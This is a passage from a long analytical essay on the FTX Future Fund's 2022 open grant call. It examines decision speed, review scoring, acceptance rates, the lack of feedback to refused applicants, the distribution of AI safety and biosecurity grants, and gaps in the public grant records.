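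Applicants expected an email with a copy of their answers. About a dozen people wrote under the launch post that they had not received one. One applicant eventually found the email in a spam folder and posted its subject line under other people's comments so they could search for it. Another resubmitted the entire application and still got no confirmation.

Some applicants also had trouble learning the fund's decisions. In April, an applicant complained of hearing nothing, and Ketan Ramakrishnan replied that the fund's email had bounced and that he had resent it. Someone who had submitted two proposals received a rejection that did not identify either one.

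The fund promised a third applicant news by 20 April, but none came. The applicant wrote to the fund in early May, waited eight days without an answer, and then complained on the forum. Ramakrishnan resolved the matter that day. One commenter said two friends had similar experiences, and both got answers a few weeks after they followed up with the fund.

In July, more than three months after the call closed, another applicant had still not heard back and asked whether that meant rejection. The applicant explained that the confirmation email had come from an address that did not accept replies, and Ramakrishnan got in touch later that day.

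These cases are few compared with the 1,700 applications, but they exclude applicants who never looked at the forum. They also make the 99% figure slightly doubtful, because the fund could record a decision as sent when the applicant had not seen it.

Many universities cannot process a grant until they know who is paying. An applicant at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status four days before the deadline. Beckstead had already posted an address for another university, but Berkeley also needed the other details.

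The University of California, Santa Cruz, asked twice, 40 days apart, for proof that the foundation legally existed. Forum users downvoted both requests, although the fund's website told people to post questions there. One commenter called this "a bad look". When the University of California, Irvine, raised the issue in June, Ramakrishnan replied the next day by private message, which did not help other universities with the same question.

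### The case for speed

Beckstead and colleagues wanted to make it "fast and easy for great projects to get funded", partly because this would serve the fund's mission directly. That assumes waiting for money harms good projects.

The best-known evidence came from Fast Grants, a programme for Covid-19 research. According to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, the programme's founders designed an application that took no more than 30 minutes and committed to deciding within 48 hours. Two commenters compared the Future Fund with Fast Grants, and one believed Fast Grants had inspired it.

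The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 32% said the grant had accelerated their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One grant funded SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 spit test from Yale. Its researchers could not get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

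The 64% figure is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of speed, since a slower grant might have made some of the same projects possible. Recipients also have some reason to speak well of a funder. A few months mattered more than usual during a pandemic that was killing thousands of Americans a day, while most projects to improve the long-term future can probably wait a little longer.

In May, one commenter asked when the fund would finish its decisions, because applicants were having to choose whether to accept other work that they thought less valuable. The fund's best example of why speed mattered came from regranting. A law student had an offer from a law firm that would soon expire. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and the student went into biosecurity policy instead.

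A short timetable also depends on most decisions being easy. Beckstead said the staff could often tell quickly that an idea had a lot of upside and little downside, or that it wasn't a fit. If so, a funder can decide these cases in days without much loss of quality and take longer over the rest, as the fund's exceptions allowed. The many quick refusals support this, although a quick refusal can be a mistake that nobody discovers.

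The fund also wanted a fast and easy process because it would make its experiments more decisive. If a funder with a long form and a six-month wait receives few good proposals, there may have been few good projects, or the application process may have put their founders off. A short form and a quick answer make the second explanation less likely, so the funder learns more from a disappointing result.

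One rejected applicant enthusiastically praised the fund's quick decisions and lack of red tape, and argued that many large grant programmes put up barriers to the people likely to achieve the most. The applicant thought the fund's greatest effect might be to persuade other funders to simplify their procedures.

### Whether two weeks was long enough

The commenter whose complaint led Beckstead to quote the website thought a complex review system was "almost impossible to achieve at that timeline", especially with so many applicants. They were glad the fund had taken more time where it needed to, but said the delays might have forced people to change their plans. They also suggested the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or how difficult grantmaking is.

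Beckstead agreed that some proposals had not received decisions within 14 days and that "perhaps we should have communicated more carefully", but he thought what had happened matched the text on the website "pretty closely". He was right about the wording, but his reply did not address the harder part of the complaint, which was whether anyone could review this many proposals well in that time.

The workload shows why people worried. Two people reviewed each application, for a total of at least 3,400 readings. Even if the fund had spread these evenly from its launch until two weeks after the call closed, its staff of four and any outside helpers would have had to do nearly 100 a day. That is possible if most applications take a few minutes, but it leaves little time for an unfamiliar idea that is hard to explain in 100 words.

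Two days before the deadline, a reader had raised the related worry that a small team judging many short proposals quickly might rely on applicants' eminence, which would favour elite universities and well-known effective altruist organisations. The reader accepted that this might be partly rational, but argued that extra money does less for institutions that already have plenty, and that the fund could miss people with new perspectives.

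Another commenter doubted that the fund could sensibly allocate $100 million to $1 billion a year through a two-week process while saying it could not give applicants feedback. Beckstead answered that the open call had given out far less than $100 million, and that larger or more complex grants often took more than two weeks. This is a good answer about the biggest grants but less reassuring about ordinary ones, since 55 of the 69 awards were for less than $500,000.

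One of the commenters who made the comparison with Fast Grants also pointed out a weakness in it. The US National Institutes of Health spend more than $40 billion a year, so Fast Grants was a tiny addition to an established system and could be loose. The FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, where its decisions would largely make up the funding system. The commenter urged it to invest much more in its process and communication, without slowing down.

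The staff found the call "pretty time-consuming and distracting". Beckstead and colleagues blamed the volume of applications, the time spent on borderline cases, and their statement that they would aim to decide most proposals within 14 days. The fund had not limited the number of applications. The timing made the problem worse, because the two weeks after the deadline ended in early April, just as the fund was expanding regranting to more than 100 people.

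If they ran another call, the staff would consider spending less time on borderline applications and giving more of the reviewing to contractors or regrantors. They would also consider changing the form so that applicants had to explain more concretely what they would do and how it would improve humanity's chances of surviving and flourishing thousands of years from now. They might also ask for more detail about the money applicants already had and their pending applications to other funders. These changes would mean a little more work for applicants but might save the staff some follow-up calls. The staff did not list a longer deadline for decisions among the possible changes.

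## How applications were judged and refused

Some people in the effective altruism movement suspected that the Future Fund was barely checking its grants. In May 2022, Beckstead summed up the rumour as "YOLO #sendit", internet slang for acting on impulse. He said it was inaccurate and described the steps that came before a typical grant.

### From first reading to final approval

Two people read every application to the open call. The first gave it a mark out of ten. A 4 or higher meant that the reader saw some case for funding it, and a 6 or higher meant that it deserved fairly close consideration. A proposal that the staff wanted to fund then went through the same checks as the fund's other grants:

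1. A staff member recommended it.
2. A staff member looked for red flags. If there were any, colleagues discussed them in Slack channels that the fund had created for this purpose.
3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. Another staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone reviewed it independently and gave final approval.

Beckstead did not explain how the two readers fitted into these steps, and one of them may also have made the recommendation. For most accepted applications, two or more experts in the field also read the proposal, so a typical successful application had at least four readers.

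In the second step, the staff looked for legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other effective altruist grantmakers, and harm to "community health", the movement's term for how its members treat and trust one another. One funder can interfere with another by, for example, funding a project that the other rejected because of a danger it knew about. Beckstead said the staff usually found a way to make a good grant despite such concerns, and that discussing them often improved the grant. After criticism of spending on community building, the staff began to treat community-building grants as more sensitive.

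This kind of caution can also lead a funder to reject good projects. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that their screening of regrants might have stopped some worthwhile grants because they were unsure about the downsides. The same was probably true of the open call.

The fund judged applications much more carefully than the rumour suggested, but most of the care went into proposals that someone there already wanted to support. An application that neither of its first two readers liked probably went no further. The process was therefore better at keeping the fund from backing bad projects than from refusing good ones. That makes sense if a bad project can do serious harm, but it is a weakness in a call meant to find unfamiliar ideas.

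### Judgement and calculation

A reader called MichaelStJules asked whether the staff roughly calculated the costs and benefits of each grant, and whether they would publish the calculations. The reader argued that critics would otherwise have to guess at the fund's reasoning, which takes a lot of work and can easily produce an unfair version of it.

Beckstead replied that the staff made such estimates for a minority of decisions, usually when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. For many applications he had some standard numbers in mind, such as the size of each existential risk and how easy it would be to reduce. He said his views were close to those in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000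 from nuclear war.

Numbers like these can help a funder choose between fields, but they don't help much in choosing between two proposals in the same field. Beckstead gave the most weight to whether the applicant was focused on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how quickly it seemed reasonable to expand the applicant's budget. MichaelStJules then asked whether the fund also had standard numbers for how much each type of project would reduce existential risk, which is probably the hardest part of the calculation, but nobody from the fund answered.

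Another commenter, Larks, had made structured estimates for a different grantmaker and decided against showing them to applicants. One of the main inputs was how competent the applicants seemed, which would be awkward to share with someone who had scored very low. A few proposals also came out so far ahead that almost everyone else would have looked bad by comparison. MichaelStJules suggested leaving out the competence score, or publishing estimates only for successful applicants.

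Skipping the arithmetic is reasonable when most of the inputs are guesses, but it leaves a funder with no written estimate to check its results against. When Beckstead invited people to report bad grants, he was mainly interested in those that had caused a problem someone could notice "without doing a fancy calculation". A grant that achieved nothing but caused no obvious problem would not be reported. By July, the fund was working on a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness more thoroughly, but it had already decided nearly all the open call applications.

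### What the scores show

Beckstead and colleagues published a few figures on how the first reviewer's score related to the final decision. The fund accepted 9% of the applications that scored at least 4, which were 43% of all applications, and 18% of those that scored at least 6, which were 20% of all applications.

If there were exactly 1,700 applications, about 340 scored 6 or more. The fund accepted 18% of those, so about 61 of the 69 grants came from the top fifth. About 731 applications scored 4 or more, and the fund accepted 9% of those, or about 66. It therefore accepted only about five of the roughly 390 applications that scored 4 or 5.

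| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| 4 or 5 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | well under 1% |

The two lower rows are very sensitive to rounding. The published 9% could be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%. If it was 9.4%, that would be 69 of 731, so every grant would have gone to an application that scored at least 4, and the three grants in the bottom row would be a rounding error. The middle group would have received about eight grants, a 2% chance of funding for each application. Rounding in the other figures could raise that chance to nearly 3% or lower it to almost zero. Rounding affects the top row much less, since the number of grants there must be between about 58 and 65.

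The fund almost always refused applications that its first reader marked low, but it also refused about 280 that the first reader had thought worth considering fairly closely. A lack of money is very unlikely to have been the reason.

Staff complained that borderline applications had taken up too much of their time. If most of these scored 4 or 5, debating them led to only a handful of grants. But Beckstead and colleagues did not define "borderline", and many of the difficult cases may have scored 6 or higher.

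None of this shows that the first readers were good judges. Their marks may have influenced later readers, which would make the marks look more accurate than they were. To find out, someone would have to follow the refused projects too. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the July report, suggested several ways to do this. The fund could compare projects it had narrowly accepted with those it had narrowly refused, since the two groups would be similar apart from the money. It could also decide some applications partly at random. Either way, it would need to assess all the projects a few years later. Nobody from the fund replied to the comment.

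The report also gives inconsistent totals for the open call, about $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed section. The second figure fits better with the report's breakdowns by subject and by grant size, both of which add up to at least $27 million. More than half, about $15 million, went to 14 grants of $500,000 or more.

### A 4% acceptance rate

The fund made 69 grants, accepting 4% of applications. Its leaders had already cited the low acceptance rate to defend the fund against the charge that it spent too freely. MacAskill (2022) wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* that the fund was trying to increase its giving rapidly but had rejected over 95% of applications in the open call.

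One reader, mtrazzi, found this useful. People had been speculating about the rejection rate, and mtrazzi thought effective altruism conferences had given them a false impression of how easy it was to get money, because a high proportion of attendees had grants.

Linch was surprised that anyone found the Future Fund's rejection rate helpful. Such a rate depends heavily on who applies, and a funder can raise it simply by advertising to people who are unlikely to be suitable. Linch gave the example of a Walmart in Washington, D.C., which had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014, a higher rate than the Future Fund's.

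Linch's point applies particularly well to this call because its wide advertising and short form were bound to attract many people whose work had little to do with the fund's aims. If only the applications that scored 4 or more had come in, the same 69 grants would have been about 9% of the total. If the fund had advertised only on the Effective Altruism Forum, it might have accepted a much larger share without lowering its standards.

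The 4% is also a share of applications, and some people sent more than one, so it isn't quite a given person's chance of receiving a grant. Beckstead and colleagues said that applications squarely focused on the fund's areas of interest were much more likely to succeed, but they did not say how much more likely. Someone with a serious proposal about AI or pandemics would have found that figure the most useful.

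The rejection rate shows that the fund was willing to refuse applicants, and that much of its reviewers' work went into proposals it would never support. It is weak evidence on whether the fund was careless with money, because a funder can reject 96% of applications and still give too much to the rest. The open call also accounted for only about a fifth of the fund's commitments, so its rejection rate can't show whether the fund was careful with the other four-fifths.

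### Why the fund said no

The staff did not publish reasons for individual refusals, but Beckstead and colleagues described the common problems in July. The main one was a lack of focus on the fund's aims, which let the staff reject a large majority of applications quickly. That majority was probably larger than the 57% that scored below 4, which would mean that some proposals with a weak connection to the fund's aims scored 4 or higher.

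Many applicants had also "shoehorned" their projects into one of the areas of interest. The form had a question about which area a proposal belonged to, which practically invited this, and the ten areas were broad enough to be used as labels for almost any good cause. In August, for example, after the call had closed, a reader commented under the launch post to ask the fund to help provide free books to small children in two Californian counties. The reader argued that literacy lets people take a full part in shaping the future. It does, but so does most education, and the fund was looking for unusually effective ways to protect the long-term future.

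One of the most common complaints was that applications were too vague or did not make clear what anyone would do. The staff said they were much more interested in first drafts and prototypes than in abstract descriptions. Someone proposing a forecasting website, for example, would have done better to build a rough version and send a link.

The fund was partly to blame for the vagueness of applications. Its short form left little room for a detailed plan, and applicants who followed its advice to be brief might not have uploaded further documents.

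The staff also wanted people in effective altruism to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level". "Meta" work is work on the movement itself, such as recruiting students, running conferences and giving career advice. Object-level work deals with a problem directly, for example by designing better protective equipment for a pandemic.

The open call roughly followed this preference. Ten of its 69 grants, worth about $3 million, were for effective altruism. The fund's staff gave the same area about $24 million through grants they found themselves, a third of all staff-led money. Across the three streams, it received more than any other area, including biorisk and AI. This may be because established organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism can use large sums, and a funder that already supports them may reasonably want new applicants to do something else. Still, an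 applicant who inferred the fund's preferences from its spending would have been misled.

Applicants in March could not use even this clue, because the fund had not yet published its grants. In the forum thread *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, someone asked for a list of the successful projects, partly so that future applicants could see what the fund wanted. Beckstead promised to share some of what the staff had learned, and the fund released a list of its public grants with the July report.

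### Refusing without feedback

The fund warned applicants that it would not usually explain its decisions. Steen Hoyer quoted its website as saying that its team was small and faced "capacity constraints". Hoyer also noted that the fund expected to ask some people to revise and resubmit their proposals. But the fund gave no reasons for refusing most of the 1,600 or more unsuccessful applications.

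The policy became the main subject of the comments on Beckstead's post in May. A commenter called Tee, who had worked with the leaders of effective altruist projects, said many of them were struggling to make sense of the fund's decisions. Some established organisations had received nothing, or far less than they asked for, and their leaders had no answer when supporters asked what this meant about the project's quality and whether the right person was leading it. Tee worried that people would give up on good projects or leave the movement.

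Beckstead accepted that a rejection without reasons could be frustrating and confusing. But he thought giving feedback to everyone who wanted it would take a lot of time, when staff were also running the regranting programme, hiring, and trying to reach decisions quickly. He thought doing it well might be possible, but would need "an innovative approach". Bankman-Fried was more categorical, calling it "impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications" and saying the choice was between making no grants and accepting that most applicants would hear very little.

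In a comment, Ferenc Huszár questioned how the fund could allocate huge sums well in two weeks yet be unable to give feedback. He argued that if the staff could judge the proposals, they must have formed views that they could pass on. He wrote that "any feedback is better than no feedback", and that even learning whether anyone had spent more than a minute on an application would be useful. He suggested hiring someone to follow the discussions and turn the reviewers' existing notes into feedback.

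The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A reviewer can see in two minutes that a project has nothing to do with the fund's aims, but may need much longer to write a tactful and accurate letter about it. Huszár's argument is stronger against the idea that the staff could say nothing. Reviewers who have a reason for refusing a proposal can usually state it briefly, and those who can't should perhaps look at the proposal again.

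Beckstead gave further reasons for not hiring anyone to do this. Early employees have a lasting effect on an organisation's culture, so he wanted to choose them slowly, and the existing staff would still have to check the quality of the feedback. He also worried that angry applicants, most of whom the fund did not know, might use a badly worded reply to embarrass it on Twitter or threaten a lawsuit. Even if only one letter in 1,000 caused serious trouble, a fund that sent 1,600 would have about an 80% chance of at least one such incident.

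Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued against giving applicants feedback. Wiblin expected about one recipient in 100 to get angry and cause problems, or about 16 people in this call. Wiblin also argued that managers would need to oversee the work, and that anyone able to write helpful feedback could be assessing more applications instead. Wiblin thought giving feedback properly might reduce people's chances of getting funded by 30% or 50%, and would prefer a 20% chance of a grant without feedback to a 10% chance with it.

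Most applicants would probably make the same choice, but those numbers were guesses, based on the assumption that feedback would take up much of the reviewers' time. Khorton, a commenter who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people at a time, said Wiblin was arguing against something few people had asked for. In Khorton's experience, giving feedback never made their thinking worse and sometimes improved it.

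### Standard replies

Khorton wanted the fund to write a few standard replies in advance. One would tell applicants that their project was out of scope and link to a description of what the fund supported. Another would say that the project was in scope but that the staff lacked confidence in a particular part, such as the founding team or the explanation of how the work would achieve its aim. It would add that another funder might be interested and that the applicant could try again. A third reply might cover especially bad ideas. Wiblin agreed that choosing the main reason from a list was "probably fine/good", which removed much of their disagreement.

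Charles He still worried that applicants might read too much into which standard reply they got, and that the fund would face many of the same problems as with longer feedback. He also thought that the founders of very strong projects would not be discouraged by a rejection, and that the most valuable grants came out of long relationships rather than a single proposal. In his view, grantees in effective altruism should know their fields well and have other ways to get advice.

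This may be true of people already in the movement who can ask a friend or former colleague what went wrong, but it is much less true of outsiders. The open call was meant to reach people the fund did not know, and they were the least likely to have anyone to ask.

John Maxwell had seen standard replies work on a large scale as an interviewer at TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers for jobs. TripleByte gave feedback to every candidate, including those who did badly. If a candidate used a debugger (a tool for finding faults in code) poorly, Maxwell could tick a box during the interview, and the company's email would automatically include a paragraph on the subject with links to advice. Once the paragraphs were written, feedback took about 30 seconds per candidate.

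At that rate, ticking boxes for 1,600 unsuccessful applications would have taken about 13 hours. If each of the 3,400 or so initial readings took five minutes, the reading alone took more than 280 hours. Standard replies would therefore have added about 5% to the reading time, plus the time needed to draft the standard text, which is a much smaller loss than Wiblin feared.

Maxwell thought standard paragraphs would also reduce the risks that worried Beckstead. A lawyer could check a few pages of text once, and anyone who posted a rejection on Twitter would find that many others had received the same words. TripleByte never had a lawyer check its emails, and in Maxwell's experience, fears of lawsuits and bad publicity were greatly exaggerated. But according to a hiring guide from Holloway, many managers who try giving specific reasons eventually stop because candidates react badly.

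A programming interview is also easier to comment on than a grant proposal. TripleByte could test candidates on similar skills and tell them what to practise, while the Future Fund was reading about everything from vaccines to films. But the fund's account of its refusals suggests that a few standard replies would have covered most of them. Staff kept seeing proposals that were outside the fund's aims, too vague, or forced into an area of interest, and they could have told each applicant which of these problems applied without commenting on the proposal's subject.

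Maxwell also argued that the fund was setting too high a standard for feedback, which is worth giving if it is more accurate than the explanations people invent when they receive none. The theories Maxwell had heard from rejected applicants in effective altruism were mostly very cynical.

Tee suggested giving more detailed feedback to some applicants, such as established organisations and promising individuals whom the fund did not want to discourage. Beckstead could imagine a partly standardised process for people who wanted feedback and had very nearly received a grant, and he thought TripleByte's method sounded interesting. He said the fund would reconsider the question at its next open call, but it collapsed before holding one.

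## Which AI safety applicants were funded and which were refused

Through the open call, the Future Fund made 15 grants for work on AI, worth about $5 million in total. These were 22% of the call's 69 grants and about 19% of its money, and they averaged about $330,000 each. The 16 grants for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes totaled about $12 million, an average of about $750,000.

In their July report, Beckstead and colleagues named only one of the 15 AI recipients, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University who received $1.5 million. They published no list of the people they refused, so much more is known about the overall results for AI than about individual applicants.

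### How AI compared with biosecurity

The fund's three funding streams treated the two fields very differently:

| Stream | AI grants | AI money | Biosecurity grants | Biosecurity money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 15 | about $5 million | 16 | about $12 million |
| Regranting | 60 | about $11 million | 11 | about $1 million |
| Staff-led | 1 | about $5 million | 3 | about $18 million |
| All three | 76 | about $20 million | 30 | about $30 million |

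(The AI figures add up to $21 million because of rounding.)

AI received more than twice as many grants as biosecurity, but only two-thirds as much money. Most of the AI grants came from regrantors, who gave about 11 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. The open call supplied a fifth of the fund's AI grants and roughly a quarter of its AI money.

The staff's single AI grant was worth about as much as all 15 open call grants together. The July report did not identify the recipient.

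Cost probably explains part of the difference between the two fields. Developing protective equipment or a way to sterilise air requires a laboratory and materials, while much AI safety research needs little beyond salaries and computing time. Regrantors may also have known more people in AI safety than in biosecurity, but nobody outside the fund could check because it kept the regrantors' names secret.

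The applications may also have been weaker. The staff had hoped the call would introduce them to relevant projects they might not otherwise have considered funding. Beckstead and colleagues reported that this went as expected in biosecurity and worse in other areas. They gave several examples from biosecurity but only one, Levine's, from AI alignment.

### Lionel Levine's grant

Levine, who works on probability and combinatorics, requested funding through the open call so he could focus on AI alignment. The fund gave Cornell $1.5 million for him, his students and his collaborators to work on alignment theory in the mathematics department.

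Alignment theory is the more mathematical and conceptual side of alignment research. A theorist might try to define a language model's misbehaviour precisely, or work out when a training method could be guaranteed to prevent it, whereas an experimenter might train a model and measure how often it misbehaves. A mathematician can start on such theoretical questions without a large computing budget, so the field is a fairly natural one for someone like Levine to enter.

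According to the July report, the staff found Levine's application notable because they might not have considered funding this work without the call. Levine was an established academic in another field who wanted to bring a group of people into alignment research. An established alignment organisation would probably have reached the fund some other way. The report gave no budget or research plan for the project.

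The grant was the largest of the open call grants that Beckstead and colleagues used as examples. It made up about 30% of the call's AI money (27% to 33%, allowing for rounding). The other 14 AI recipients shared about $3.5 million, an average of $250,000 each. This average, which excludes the largest grant, is a better guide to what a typical AI applicant could expect.

The fund capped indirect costs at 10%. If the $1.5 million included these costs, Cornell could keep at most about $136,000, leaving about $1.36 million for the research. At a 40% rate, which Charles He had said was common for universities, Cornell would have kept about $429,000.

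Open Philanthropy also recommended $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's work on AI alignment and safety, according to its *Cornell University AI Safety Research*. This was a little under a quarter of what the Future Fund gave. It suggests that the Future Fund's staff were not alone in thinking well of him. It also slightly weakens the case that only an open call could have found him, since Open Philanthropy had very similar views and relied mainly on programme officers.

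Levine's case gives only weak support to the worry that hurried reviewers would favour eminent people at elite universities. He is one of 15 recipients, and he was eminent in a different field from the one he wanted to enter. If the staff had relied only on reputation within AI safety, they would have had less reason to choose him.

Another criticism, not aimed at this grant in particular, was that many of the fund's grants were too large. A commenter on the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues suggested making many smaller grants first and then "doubling down on promising ones". With the money for Levine's grant, the fund could have given 15 people $100,000 each. But it would have had to assess each of them and probably arrange some supervision, whereas a professor can recruit and supervise students without the funder's help. The commenter's approach suits someone with an untested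 idea better than a professor who has to promise students several years of support.

### AI grants that did not come from the open call

Most of the AI grants that the fund described publicly in July came from regrantors. They included its best-known AI grant, $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models. Beckstead and colleagues linked Ought's work to alignment through "process-based systems". The idea is to supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, because people may be able to check each step even when they can't judge the final result.

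Ought received nearly half of the regranted AI money. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000, well below the open call's average even when Levine's grant is excluded.

Other AI regrants included:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars Program | up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when AI would outperform people |
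| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for detecting whether a neural network will suddenly change its behaviour under hidden conditions |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Salary and computing for alignment research |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | AI safety research |
| Adversarial Robustness Prizes | $30,000 | Awards for papers at a computer vision conference, favouring work relevant to long-term threats |

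Regrantors also gave $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for three years of work on AI policy and high-skilled immigration. These examples cover research, training, prizes and policy, but they can't show how the open call divided its own AI money, because the regrantors had sought out their recipients or already knew them, and could make much smaller grants.

Several of the prizes resemble the fund's project ideas. The robustness awards, for example, concerned the same weakness in image classifiers that the staff had suggested as the subject of a large alignment prize. The organisers of those awards received their money through a regrantor, so people who took up ideas from the public list did not always use the public application form.

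The fund's labels can also mislead someone counting AI safety grants. A $500,000 regrant went to the Public Editor Project, which uses machine learning to label misinformation and reasoning errors in the news rather than researching the dangers of AI. The open call also gave $1 million to Non-trivial Pursuits to help students plan careers on the world's most pressing problems. Some of those students might go into AI safety, but the grant's description did not mention AI. The figure of 15 therefore covers the grants that the fund filed under AI, not every open call grant that might have helped AI safety.

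### Why there were few small grants

The open call's $100,000 minimum made it poorly suited to newcomers to AI safety who wanted a few months' salary. The day before the call closed, Simon Skade asked under the launch announcement whether the fund wanted requests for about $5,000 for a few months of research, and another applicant pointed out the minimum.

The six applicants who received less than $50,000 may have asked for at least $100,000 and received less than half of it, or the staff may have made exceptions for people who asked for less. Beckstead and colleagues did not say whether any of the six applications were for AI work.

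More than 20 of the 110 regrants below $50,000 paid promising university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. These regrants were between $3,000 and $20,000 each. The fund also made over 30 regrants for talent development and career changes, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000 depending on the length of the work and the person's seniority.

The fund preferred to have other people find and assess small AI grants, so their near absence from the open call does not mean that it thought them a bad use of money. A $5,000 grant can take nearly as long to review as a $100,000 one, and a regrantor who already knows the student applying can review it faster.

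The drawback was that a student had to know a regrantor or be noticed by one. One reader of the July report, aogara, wondered whether regrantors could benefit from "a degree of publicity", but later accepted that secrecy was reasonable, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund had a history of supporting similar people. Despite its similar name, that fund had no direct connection to the FTX Future Fund. Linch encouraged people who wanted to train for technical AI safety research to apply there, and said it had more capacity, including a network of advisers, to assess them than many individual regrantors did.

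As a compromise, Gavin suggested that a regrantor anonymously post what they were looking for, with an application form. This would have let strangers apply without exposing the regrantor to flattery and lobbying. The regrantor would also have been running a small open call, and would have had to read and refuse strangers' applications just as the original open call did.

### The refused applicants

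Beckstead and colleagues published the number of AI grants but not the number of AI applications, so nobody outside the fund can calculate an acceptance rate for AI proposals. If about 370 of the 1,700 applications were about AI, the rate was 4%, the same as for other applicants, but if there were 150, it was 10%.

The true acceptance rate for serious AI proposals was probably well above 4%, since AI was one of the fund's top priorities. But the fund accepted only 18% of all applications that scored at least 6 out of 10. If it accepted AI proposals with those scores at the same rate, and all 15 grants went to them, there would have been about 83 such proposals, of which it refused 68. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the refused AI applicants could easily have included dozens of people whom at least one reader took seriously.

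A count of AI applications would also have been flawed, because applicants chose their own area of interest and many stretched their proposals to fit one. Someone selling a business tool that used machine learning could have chosen AI. An acceptance rate based on these labels might therefore look very low even if the fund had accepted a large share of the real safety proposals.

Public accounts by refused applicants give little information about which AI safety projects were refused. None of the people who reported a rejection under the launch announcement said their project was about AI safety.

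The comments do not show that AI safety applicants were mostly successful or content. Many commenters were outsiders with no other way to contact the fund, whereas people already working in AI safety could often ask a colleague or write to a staff member privately. People in the field also had a reason to keep quiet, since it had few funders and a public complaint might annoy the next one. However, people who feel badly treated are more likely to write about a refusal than those who simply apply elsewhere. Because these tendencies work in opposite directions, even a dozen detailed accounts would be weak evidence of how the fund treated AI safety applicants in general.

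Any such account would also need checking, because the fund received proposals through several routes. When someone asked in June about the status of a proposal, Ketan Ramakrishnan asked whether it had come through the open call, the regranting programme, the expression of interest form or some other route. If a researcher later said that "FTX" had refused them, a regrantor may have made the decision. Others had been promised money and lost it when FTX collapsed in November, unlike applicants who were refused in April.

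### Gaps in the record of grants

The fund listed its public grants individually on its website, with one page for regrants and another for all other grants. Visitors could filter the second page to show only open call grants or only staff-led ones. In principle, they could find the names of Levine's 14 fellow recipients this way.

Vipul Naik reported two problems with that page under the launch announcement on 9 September 2022. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship that was listed on 31 August had disappeared. A grant to Michael Robkin appeared on the full list but not under either filter, although every grant on the page should have belonged to one stream or the other. Naik asked what had happened in both cases, but nobody from the fund replied in the thread.

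Robkin's grant came from the open call but wasn't labeled properly, since Beckstead and colleagues had discussed his work on protective equipment among the open call's results. The missing Charity Entrepreneurship grant is harder to explain. The recipient might have declined the money, the fund might have reversed its decision, or someone might have deleted the entry by accident.

Neither grant was for AI, but the same faults could affect a count of the AI grants. Anyone relying on the open call filter would miss an unlabeled grant such as Robkin's. It is safer to start with every AI grant on the unfiltered page and remove the staff-led ones. By the time of the July report there was only one staff-led AI grant, worth about $5 million, so any smaller AI grant on the page by then almost certainly came from the open call.

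This works less well for later versions of the page. The fund updated it in September with a higher total, and an AI grant added over the summer could have been staff-led. A later copy might therefore appear to list more than 15 open call grants for AI, or fewer if some had disappeared.

The website stopped working in mid-December 2022. A copy remained online at a design company's web address, but its list of grants dated from June. People looking for the final version had to use the Internet Archive, which had saved the grants page on 1 November and the regrants page on 24 October.

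Even those copies may be incomplete. In the forum thread *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants that were made* (2022), someone linked to both and said the lists were shorter than expected. Marcus Abramovitch replied that he was "pretty sure" they contained all the fund's grants, which he put at around $100 million. But in July the fund had already reported $132 million in grants and investments, and it expected to make about $25 million more soon. If his total was roughly right, the public lists left out at least $30 million. The fund had described them only as lists of its public grants, so some recipients may never have appeared there.

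## The bet on outside founders and scalable projects

The staff hoped the open call would bring them founders they had never heard of, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice* and might start a project in one of the fund's areas of interest if someone explained what was needed. Beckstead and colleagues reported in July that they "didn't really get much of that". Most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked in those areas or belonged to the effective altruism community.

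At the launch, Beckstead and colleagues had said they were starting with decentralised methods because they could test these quickly and, if they worked, get a lot of output for little staff time. They also liked the idea that other people would cover their blind spots. For an open call to work this way, four things had to be true:

- Able founders existed outside the fund's network.
- They mainly lacked a clear description of what the fund wanted and easy money to start it.
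- A public call could reach them and get a usable proposal out of them within three weeks.
- A small team could pick them out from everyone else who applied.

The fund never set out its reasoning as a list like this, and it was not especially confident. The staff had thought that "maybe" such people were out there. In July they compared what they had expected with what they got:

| What the staff wanted | How it went |
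|---|---|
| Founders from neighbouring networks starting new projects | Worse than expected |
| Ambitious proposals from within effective altruism | Somewhat better than expected |
| Massively scalable projects | Worse than expected |
| Projects from the project ideas list | About as expected |
| Relevant projects they might not otherwise have considered | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere |
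| All this without a huge amount of time | Worse than expected |

The call needed all four assumptions to be true, so the shortage of new founders does not show which one was wrong. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there was only about a 41% chance that all four were.

### Whether the founders existed

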